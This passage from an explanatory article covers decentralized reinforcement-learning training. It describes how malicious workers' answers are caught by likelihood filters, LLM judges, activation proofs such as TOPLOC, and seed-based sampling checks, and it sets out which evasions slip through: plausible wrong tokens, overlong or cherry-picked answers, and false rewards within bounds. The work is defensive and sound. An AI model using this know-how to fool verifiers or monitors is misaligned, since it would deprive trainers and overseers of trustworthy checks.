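If all machines hold identical models, each one can run the answers it receives through its own copy. The defence that Blagoev and colleagues tested rejects an answer unless every token is among the 50 to which the model assigns the highest probability at that point. This is a crude likelihood test, and it requires one pass through the model per answer, much less than writing the answer requires. It stopped two of the four kinds of unwanted behaviour. It failed against one whose wrong tokens were plausible enough to stay in the top 50, and against the overlong answers, which the model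 itself had generated.

If the machines hold different models, an improbable answer may come from another honest model. Blagoev and colleagues therefore used a separate language model as a judge in this case and removed the reward from any answer it classified as malicious. The judge stopped the same two kinds of behaviour. The third kind spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the judge again did not stop the overlong answers.

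The judge took a lot of compute to run because it had 14 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the models being trained. It also accepted only 74.75% of a set of good, honest solutions. When it gave a verdict without written reasoning, it accepted 95% of them, but the share of one kind of malicious answer it accepted rose from 3.75% to 86%. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the honest solutions but still accepted 37% of those malicious answers.

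Blagoev and colleagues reject the simpler defence of filtering out answers with unusual rewards because, like a trimmed mean, it would also discard the rare early successes that a model needs to improve.

### Verifying outside machines

Systems that accept work from strangers need a way to check it that takes much less computation than repeating it. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on answers generated by volunteers' computers around the world. Trusted validators checked the answers before trusted machines used them to compute the updates.

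The main check comes from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. For every 32 tokens, the worker packs the 128 largest activations from the last layer into a 258-byte proof. The validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the proof. Checking can be up to 100 times as fast as writing, because the validator can process all the tokens at once, whereas the worker had to produce them one after another.

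Two honest machines with different graphics processors rarely get exactly the same numbers, so the proof uses the largest values, which rounding errors affect least. In the experiments of Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, instructions or numerical precision, and it never rejected an honest proof. Making the proofs slowed the workers in INTELLECT-2 by only about 1%.

Validators can save more time by checking a random sample of a worker's batches, since the worker does not know which ones they will pick. If they check 10% of the batches, a worker that cheats in 50 of them has a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, while a worker that cheats in one has a 90% chance. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated faults than rare ones.

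*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a newer system that uses a 4-byte fingerprint of the 32 largest values for every token. The fingerprint is meant to keep out answers from outdated or modified copies of the model, while allowing for numerical differences between types of hardware.

A matching fingerprint does not prove that the model wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) points out that a worker could write any text, run it through the correct model and submit a perfect proof. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore add checks on the tokens. If a smaller model writes the text and the correct model only supplies the proof, too many tokens have a low probability under the correct model. The system also assigns questions by a fixed formula so that workers can't pick easy ones.

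Together, these checks are meant to establish which model produced an answer, but they don't establish whether the answer is a fair sample of what the model would write. A worker could sample 80 answers from the right model and submit the one it prefers. The server would then learn from the worker's selection instead of a fair sample from the policy. This is why the likelihood defence could not stop the overlong answers.

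Karvonen and colleagues' method can close most of this gap. A program samples from a policy using pseudo-random numbers, which are completely determined by a starting number called the seed. If the validator knows the seed, it can repeat the draw and check which token the model should have picked. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. If the server also assigns the seed, the worker has almost no choice about which answer to submit.

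The remaining mismatches come from numerical noise in honest workers. *DiFR* cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and still produced 80 different texts. The validator therefore has to set its threshold using examples from trusted hardware. An honest worker with an unusual processor might still fail, but a threshold that allows for many processors makes small deviations harder to detect.

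A shared seed would also let the server detect wrong actions in Pong that the likelihood test misses. Even when RIGHT and LEFT each have a probability of 0.5, the server could work out that the policy drew RIGHT at a particular step, so a record of LEFT would be wrong. Within one update, the server would detect a permanently reversed worker that records the actions it executes.

None of these methods checks whether the answer is useful or harmless, or whether a worker reported its reward correctly. INTELLECT-2 requires reported rewards to lie within set bounds, but a false reward inside those bounds would pass. These methods also cannot check what happens after the policy chooses an action. A robot's computer could prove that it ran the correct network with the correct seed and chose to turn right, even if a crossed cable made the robot turn left.
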